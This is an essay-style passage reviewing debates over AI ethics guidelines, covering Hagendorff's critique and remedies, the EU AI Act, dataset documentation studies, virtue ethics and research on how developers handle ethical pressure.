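The duties for high-risk systems, which draw most on the guidelines, were also originally due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The date for a particular system can be checked in the current text of the Act.

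So guidelines do not always prevent law, and the expert group's guidelines supplied much of this law's content. But the case cannot show whether they delayed it, because no one can observe what would have happened if Europe had skipped the guidelines and started drafting in 2018. The two years between the guidelines and the proposal could have been necessary preparation, or time in which companies built products and lobbied. Hagendorff's complaint also concerns guidelines written by industry, whereas the Commission, which can propose laws, set up this expert group, so the case provides little evidence about his claim. Testing it would require evidence such as lobbying records, or lawmakers citing a company's principles as a reason to vote against a bill.

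### The critics and the defenders

Other authors mostly accepted that guidelines lack enforcement but disagreed about what was to blame. In *AI ethics should not remain toothless!*, Rességuier and Rodrigues (2020) argue that using ethics as a substitute for law invites abuse, especially by industry. They also argue that ethics has its own force, which a field too focused on principles barely uses. Hagendorff had called the lack of enforcement an essential weakness of ethics. If Rességuier and Rodrigues are right, it is not a weakness of ethics, because enforcement is the job of law.

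Munn is harsher. He calls AI principles meaningless, because words like "sustainability" can suit anyone, including the oil and gas industry. He calls them isolated, because the courses and work culture of the engineers who should apply them largely ignore ethics. He also calls them toothless, citing Hagendorff. Finally, he considers them dangerous because they take money and expertise away from better work, though he gives no figures for this.

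He also attacks Hagendorff for writing that technical fixes exist, or could exist, for fairness and privacy, and finds it "stunning" that anyone could dismiss these issues as "resolved". The word "resolved" is Munn's. Hagendorff was explaining why some topics appear in so many guidelines, and elsewhere in the paper he says that the AI boom coincides with a "post-privacy society". But Munn is right that fairness has no purely technical solution, as a small example shows.

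Suppose a bank uses software to flag applicants who are likely to default on a loan. In group A, 50 of 100 people would default, and in group B, 20 of 100. The software catches 80% of the defaulters in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group really would default. By these two measures, it treats the groups identically. But in group A it flags 50 people, including 10 of the 50 who would have repaid, and in group B it flags 20, including 4 of the 80 who would have repaid. Someone who would have repaid therefore has a 20% chance of being wrongly flagged in group A and a 5% chance in group B. Unless the predictions are perfect, the bank cannot equalise all three measures while the default rates differ, so someone has to make a moral choice about which to equalise.

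The philosopher Björn Lundgren, replying to Munn, uses the same kind of conflict to defend guidelines. He argues that a broad principle such as fairness can identify the value at stake, and a more detailed requirement can then oblige developers to choose a measure, apply it and tell people which one they chose. He cites a guideline with more than 70 such requirements, including one to balance explainability against performance according to the setting, so that accuracy may matter more in healthcare and explainability more in policing. He also accuses Munn of picking bad examples, and notes that many guidelines already include the audits, transparency and consultation Munn wants.

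This is a good answer to the charge that principles are meaningless, but a weaker one to the other two charges. One requirement Lundgren quotes is to establish a common culture that strongly promotes ethical behaviour, and it is hard to see how an auditor would decide whether a company had done so. He says the remedy for missing enforcement must come from outside the guidelines, for instance from law or from self-certification like the EU's CE mark, which manufacturers put on products to declare that they meet EU standards. But the CE mark works partly because authorities can penalise a false one, so his example supports Hagendorff's complaint about missing enforcement, even if it moves the blame away from the guidelines.

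Elizabeth Seger, who works on AI governance, defends keeping principles broad. She argues that they provide a starting point for specific rules, as with the AI Act, and shape a profession's culture by changing which questions its members ask and what they are ashamed of. Her model is medicine, where "doctor knows best" gave way to informed consent after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. A doctor who believes in patients' autonomy will make sure they understand a treatment instead of just getting their signature on a consent form.

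Seger wants regulation alongside principles. Her cultural argument is plausible but difficult to test, because medicine had review boards and lawsuits over consent as well as principles, and AI developers' growing interest in ethics since 2020 has several possible causes. The protests at Google give it some support. Although the employees who objected in 2026 lost, they behaved like members of a profession with its own norms.

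Recent assessments have not settled the argument. In February 2026, two months before the Pentagon deal, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) still described Google as applying its AI Principles to its products and research. *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics* (O'Hara, 2026) is closer to Hagendorff on enforcement. O'Hara observes that no one can force a developer to be ethical, and thinks that on privacy, data protection law already outweighs ethical considerations. He also suspects that established companies welcome ethical codes because they raise costs for start-ups. That fits badly with the charge that codes change nothing, because a code raises costs only if companies follow it. O'Hara, too, places his hopes in the character of individual developers.

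## Hagendorff's remedies: technical detail and virtues

Hagendorff ends *The Ethics of AI Ethics* with two remedies. He wants ethicists to go much further into the technical detail of machine learning, but also to look away from the technology, towards the character of the people who build it. He calls doing both a balancing act. By 2022 he had largely given up on the call for more technical detail.

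### Microethics and the datasheet

Hagendorff calls his first remedy microethics, which means working out ethics at the level of particular technical tasks. When a guideline calls for "human-centred" AI, engineers have to guess what that requires, and he thinks this vagueness encourages them to treat ethics as someone else's job.

Hagendorff cites *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) as an example of a better approach. In it, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset used to train AI come with a standard document. The dataset's creators would explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled the data, which uses they advise against, and who maintains it.

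Suppose a developer is building a dictation tool for a hospital and finds a large collection of recorded speech. According to its datasheet, nearly all the speakers were students. She can look for recordings of older people, or test the tool on older patients before anyone relies on it. A principle of fairness would have given her a reason to care about those patients, but she needed the datasheet to learn that the collection left them out. But the datasheet can't help her if her manager refuses to pay for more recordings.

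Brent Mittelstadt addressed the same problem in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), arguing that AI ethics had borrowed medicine's principles without the conditions that make them work there. Doctors share an aim (the patient's health), a long professional history, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. A tool like the datasheet can supply only a method, not the other three conditions.

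Morley, Floridi and colleagues, in *From What to How* (2020), sorted the available tools into a grid of ethical principles and seven stages of development, from business case to monitoring. The tools were unevenly spread, with many for explaining a finished model's outputs, and most came with little help on how to use them.

### Who fills in the form

*Datasheets for Datasets* has more than 2,000 citations, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), which also notes that such documents are often inconsistent and incomplete.

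Most of the data on actual use comes from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. A study of 7,433 dataset pages by Yang and colleagues, cited in *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), found documentation for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets but only 7.9% of those with no downloads. The second figure is less bad than it looks, since poor documentation does no harm if nobody downloads the dataset. Documentation is worse for models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.9 million models on the site name their training datasets in the field meant for it. Many of these models are probably experiments, as fewer than 8% have a "like", and some developers may name their data elsewhere.

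A dataset's documentation page can also omit important information. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked the pages of 100 popular datasets from four sites against a list based mostly on the datasheet proposal. Very few had more than half the listed information. The pages described earlier uses for 95 of the datasets but advised against particular uses for only two, and none analysed how the dataset might affect the people in it. The researchers read only the page where users download the data, so some of the missing information may be in accompanying papers.

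Rondina and colleagues found links to papers or systems that had used a dataset for 92% of the datasets on Hugging Face and all of those in the UCI repository, but for none on Kaggle or OpenML. They attribute such differences to whether a site's standard page has a place for the information. If they are right, a small change to a web form can improve documentation more than appealing to the people who fill it in.

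Requirements can do the same. According to *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), the AI conference NeurIPS now requires authors who submit datasets to provide a structured datasheet or standard metadata, while the comparable conferences ICML and ICLR don't ask for a datasheet or checklist.

The largest developers are still secretive about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that the average company's score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the most opaque areas. The fall is partly due to new questions and companies added to the index in 2025. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored above average, though transparent companies may have been more willing to sign.

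Microethics produced a good tool, but busy people often skip it unless a website, a conference or a regulator asks for it, so Hagendorff's complaint about missing enforcement also applies to his own best example.

### Rules, character and an order to ship

Hagendorff's second remedy draws on virtue ethics, which starts from good character. He contrasts it with deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties, and he classifies the usual AI ethics guideline as deontological.

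A manager might order a developer to release applicant-screening software by Friday, although nobody has tested it for bias. A deontologist would ask which duties apply. The developer owes her employer reasonable obedience, but she also has a duty not to expose applicants to a serious risk of unfair rejection. If the second duty outweighs the first, she must refuse, and so must anyone else in her position.

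A virtue ethicist would ask what an honest and courageous person would do there, whether she has raised the problem before, and whether a two-day trial would be enough. An honest and courageous person would probably tell the manager plainly that the software is untested, propose the trial and refuse to sign off without it.

Rule-based ethics and virtue ethics may well recommend the same thing. Hagendorff is interested in whether developers act on the recommendation, because a developer can know the rule perfectly and still ship software that breaks it. Virtue ethics at least addresses how she might become someone who wouldn't ship it.

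Hagendorff contrasts deontology with virtue ethics too sharply. AI guidelines took several principles from medical ethics, including doing good, which users must weigh against the others. A utilitarian could accept all of these principles. Kant, the most famous deontologist, devoted half of *The Metaphysics of Morals* to virtue. In practice, the two approaches amount to publishing a list of principles and training people, and a company can do both.

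In 2020 Hagendorff agreed. He wanted virtues to "augment" the existing approach, and he asked for institutional changes too:

- binding law
- independent audits of AI systems
- bodies that handle complaints and compensate people for harm
- more ethics in university courses

He gave these demands a single paragraph and noted that hardly any had been met. They would do more about enforcement than anything else in his remedy. His account of virtue leads away from enforcement, since he says ethics on this model must no longer aim to "limit, control, or steer".

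### Four virtues, and two to protect them

Hagendorff developed his virtue approach in *AI virtues* (2020), a preprint whose final version came out in 2022. In the preprint, he argues combatively that AI ethicists should stop repeating bullet points from ethics codes. The 2022 version presents virtues as a complement to principles.

Hagendorff collected the principles listed in reviews of AI guidelines, including his own review. For each principle, he asked which trait, once internalized, would motivate people to act in ways likely to satisfy it. An honest developer, for example, will tend to admit mistakes and disclose where training data came from, which is roughly what transparency requires. He concluded that four traits cover all the principles.

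He then added two "second-order" virtues in response to bounded ethicality, the psychological and situational limits that keep people from acting on their own values. The table shortens his lists.

| Virtue | What it is meant to do |
|---|---|
| Justice | Satisfy principles of fairness, inclusion and diversity |
| Honesty | Satisfy principles of transparency, explainability and openness about errors |
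| Responsibility | Satisfy principles of accountability, accuracy and concern for long-term consequences |
| Care | Satisfy principles of safety, privacy, well-being and sustainability |
| Prudence | Counter a person's own biases, such as favouring their group or excusing their past conduct |
| Fortitude | Counter outside pressure from money, deadlines, colleagues and bosses |

Prudence here means recognising one's own weak spots. A team may sincerely value safety and still accept a rushed quality check, or describe a harmful product so blandly that nobody feels responsible for it. Fortitude is the courage to object. In one of Hagendorff's examples, which is close to the case above, an employee insists on a pilot for a risky product that managers want to release as fast as possible.

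To develop these traits, he suggests that individuals learn about the virtues and about practical fixes for problems such as bias, commit themselves publicly and discuss their decisions with colleagues. He also suggests that organisations build a caring culture, hire more women, reduce time pressure, welcome outside criticism and choose managers who set a good example.

Some of the support for this list is poor. Hagendorff cites the experiment with the ACM code as evidence that an ethical climate affects decisions while codes do not. But the researchers did not vary the climate, so they could not have measured its effect.

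Hagendorff also reverses his first remedy in the 2022 version. In 2020 he criticised ethicists for avoiding technical detail, but he now writes that his own framework contains none and that it is "naïve" to believe that ethical research is suited to supplying it. He thinks developers should find the methods themselves, motivated by virtue. Just before this, he repeats his old criticism of guidelines, but he doesn't say that he has changed his mind.

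The later view is more realistic about who can write such tools, given that a computer scientist led the work on datasheets. But it gives up the valuable help that philosophers can offer if they understand the measures of fairness. A motivated developer still has to choose between conflicting measures, as in the example of the bank's loan software, and a strong sense of justice isn't enough for her to decide which one to equalise.

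### Can fortitude answer the situationists?

Philosophers such as Gilbert Harman and John Doris have used psychology experiments to argue that circumstances explain behaviour better than character does. In one that Hagendorff cites, by Darley and Batson (1973), seminary students came across a man slumped in a doorway. About 63% of those with time to spare offered help, compared with 10% of those in a great hurry. If hurrying has such a large effect, training people to be caring seems unlikely to achieve much.

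Hagendorff replies in the 2022 version that this is compatible with virtue ethics, because the purpose of fortitude is to counter the influence of situations. In Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, most participants gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks when told to. Hagendorff adds that fortitude can explain why some people defied the experimenter.

This reply assumes what it has to show. Situationists doubt that people have stable traits that hold up under pressure, and he answers by proposing another such trait, fortitude. Calling the people who defied Milgram brave describes what they did without explaining it. To test the reply, researchers would have to measure fortitude first and then see whether it predicted who refused, preferably at work and some months later. They would also have to show that training can increase it. The meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart and colleagues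 linked some individual characteristics to unethical choices, so character is relevant, but this does not show that a course in fortitude would work.

Hagendorff's measures for organisations are more convincing, though several of them change people's situation rather than their character. A company that reduces time pressure, for example, may get better decisions without making anyone more virtuous.

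The evidence for his list of pressures is also uneven. Hagendorff writes that money leads to decisions "proven to be less social, less ethical or less cooperative". He cites, among other studies, one by Vohs, Mead and Goode (2006), who found that people subtly reminded of money gave less help to others. When Lodder, Ong and colleagues (2019) pooled 246 experiments on such reminders, they found a modest average effect and signs that failed studies had gone unpublished. In experiments with a plan registered in advance, the effect was close to zero. Bonuses and share options may still corrupt people, but this research is not evidence that they do.

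He also cites a study by Williams and Bargh (2008), in which holding a warm cup of coffee made people judge a stranger more warmly. Chabris and colleagues (2019) repeated both of its experiments with larger samples and found no effect.

These failures weaken his account of bounded ethicality but help his defence of character. If trivial details of a situation don't affect people's behaviour so easily, situationists lose some of their most striking evidence. Better studies support the influence of authority and deadlines, which are the pressures that matter most in a company.

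### What the virtues inherit

Hagendorff took his virtues from guidelines, so they could have the same gaps. He acknowledges that African and South American countries are missing from the debate and that his selection probably leans Western, but he doesn't discuss whether it also has the omissions he criticized in 2020.

Virtues have an advantage over principles here, because a caring developer might notice the workers who label data even if the committee that wrote the guideline forgot them. Hagendorff's table lists hidden costs under care.

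The bigger problem is that his test is too easy to pass. A conscientious person would be more likely to satisfy almost any principle, so conscientiousness alone might cover the whole list. He doesn't report which traits he tried and rejected. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, whose work he draws on, names twelve virtues for a technological age, including humility and self-control. Both seem at least as useful as his four to someone racing to build a powerful AI system, but guidelines rarely ask for them, so someone who starts from guidelines is unlikely to find them.

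A developer who lacks fortitude faces no penalty, just like one who ignores a guideline. Hagendorff now even argues that programmes based on simple rewards and punishments are "very likely to fail". He cites a study by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in which Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents treated the fine as a price. But the fine was only about three dollars, so the study doesn't show that a penalty a company can't comfortably afford would fail. Research on codes of conduct also supports enforcement.

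He says in the 2022 version that ethics cannot match the force of law, and that virtue ethics is perhaps less suited than principles to inspiring legislation. That is a large concession, since officials could turn "human oversight" into an article of the AI Act, but it is difficult to imagine an article that requires fortitude.

He may also be too pessimistic about teaching principles. He argues that training that conveys only explicit knowledge will very likely not change behaviour, and cites work by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, who found that ethics professors behave no better than other academics. But Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) later assigned 1,332 students to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Among those who discussed meat, the share of campus food purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45%, while the other group's share didn't change.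 An argument about a specific choice seems to have changed what some students did, which is encouraging for microethics.

### An afternoon at a bank

Research on whether AI developers can learn these virtues through training has barely begun. Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe (2025), in *The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI*, brought together seven employees of a bank in the Netherlands who had worked with AI for detecting fraud and terrorist financing. Four were data scientists, two legal specialists, and one worked on compliance and ethics. A professional facilitator led them in a single discussion of about two and a half hours.

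The group began by asking, "To what extent do we want a machine to track down crime?" They then chose one participant's experience to examine. A legal specialist had taken a call from a customer whose account the bank had frozen after its system flagged her transactions. She had an Arabic surname and had donated to an Islamic foundation. Her explanation seemed plausible, but the procedure required the specialist to say that the freeze was terrorism-related and transfer the call. A manager would not change the instruction. The specialist later learned that the customer had done nothing wrong.

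The others imagined themselves taking the call. One data scientist would have felt fairly comfortable following the procedure, while another would have lost confidence in the system and wanted to protect the customer. They then argued about whether empathy improves or distorts such decisions, and eventually agreed that human dignity is important.

The session sounds worthwhile, but the study can't show that it made anyone more virtuous. The only record is a note-taker's minutes. The participants never named the virtues, and the researchers read them into the discussion afterwards. Wilders and colleagues report no comparison group or later check on anyone's behaviour. They say the case serves mainly to illustrate concepts, yet conclude that the method "strengthens fortitude".

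Disagreeing takes little courage when a facilitator has invited it. The researchers even suggest leaving senior managers out of early sessions so that people speak freely. That is sensible for a discussion, but it removes the pressure that fortitude is supposed to withstand.

The employee in the story saw the problem, felt bad about it and raised it with a manager. The customer was let down because the employee had no power to stop the process, not because the employee lacked care or honesty. Letting the employee pause the case and ask for a review would have helped the customer more than improving the employee's character.

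### What forty developers do when they are unsure

Griffin, Green and Welie (2024), in *The ethical wisdom of AI developers*, offer broader evidence. In 2022 they interviewed 40 developers around the world to learn about practical wisdom, the ability to find the right thing to do in a particular situation, which Hagendorff calls prudence. Twenty-seven of the developers said that at some time in the previous five years they had not known the ethical thing to do with a dataset or model.

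The researchers asked these developers where they had gone for help, and asked the others where they would go. Fifteen named colleagues, 11 named management, and nine said there was nowhere to go. Only one mentioned the people the system would affect, and no one mentioned a code of ethics.

That last result fits Hagendorff's original complaint very well, though people may not think of a document when asked where they go for help. The developers had also volunteered to talk about ethics, so the wider profession may well be less reflective.

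Griffin and colleagues conclude that developers have the will to act ethically but lack the skill. Four of the interviews suggest a different problem, because those developers knew what they thought was right but could not do it. When one pointed out that a credit model lent much less to women than to men, a manager answered, "it is what it is." Three of the four left their team or company. Leaving may have taken fortitude, but it also removed the people most willing to object. The barriers developers described were mostly pressure to release quickly, narrow technical work and incentives that favour profit and reputation.

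### Are moral coders enough?

In a recent exchange on the same subject in the magazine *The New Atlantis*, Dominic Burbidge (2025) argues in *AI Ethics Is Simpler Than You Think* that builders rather than regulators should shape the future of AI, and that AI ethics should grow out of the practice of programming. He starts from the view that AI is "a simple and limited instrument", which was already doubtful when he wrote it.

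In *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics* (2026), Brian Boyd replies that virtuous computer scientists are "necessary but insufficient". Both he and Hagendorff draw on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued that a practice such as medicine has its own standards of excellence. Boyd points out that MacIntyre also thought practices need well-ordered institutions. A programmer with good judgement needs an employer who wants it. Boyd says OpenAI pushed out many people who held its founding ideals as it changed from a non-profit.

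Boyd is right, and the developers who left their jobs are good evidence for his view. Burbidge's essay also points to a risk that Hagendorff missed when he turned to virtue. Appeals to programmers' good character can help hold off regulation, just as he feared guidelines would. Such appeals are even harder to check than guidelines, because an outsider can at least compare a company's conduct with its published principles.

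Boyd's own solution is to found companies that pursue profit only when it comes from helping people flourish. He doesn't say what would keep them that way once investors wanted more profit, and by his own account OpenAI also began with good intentions.
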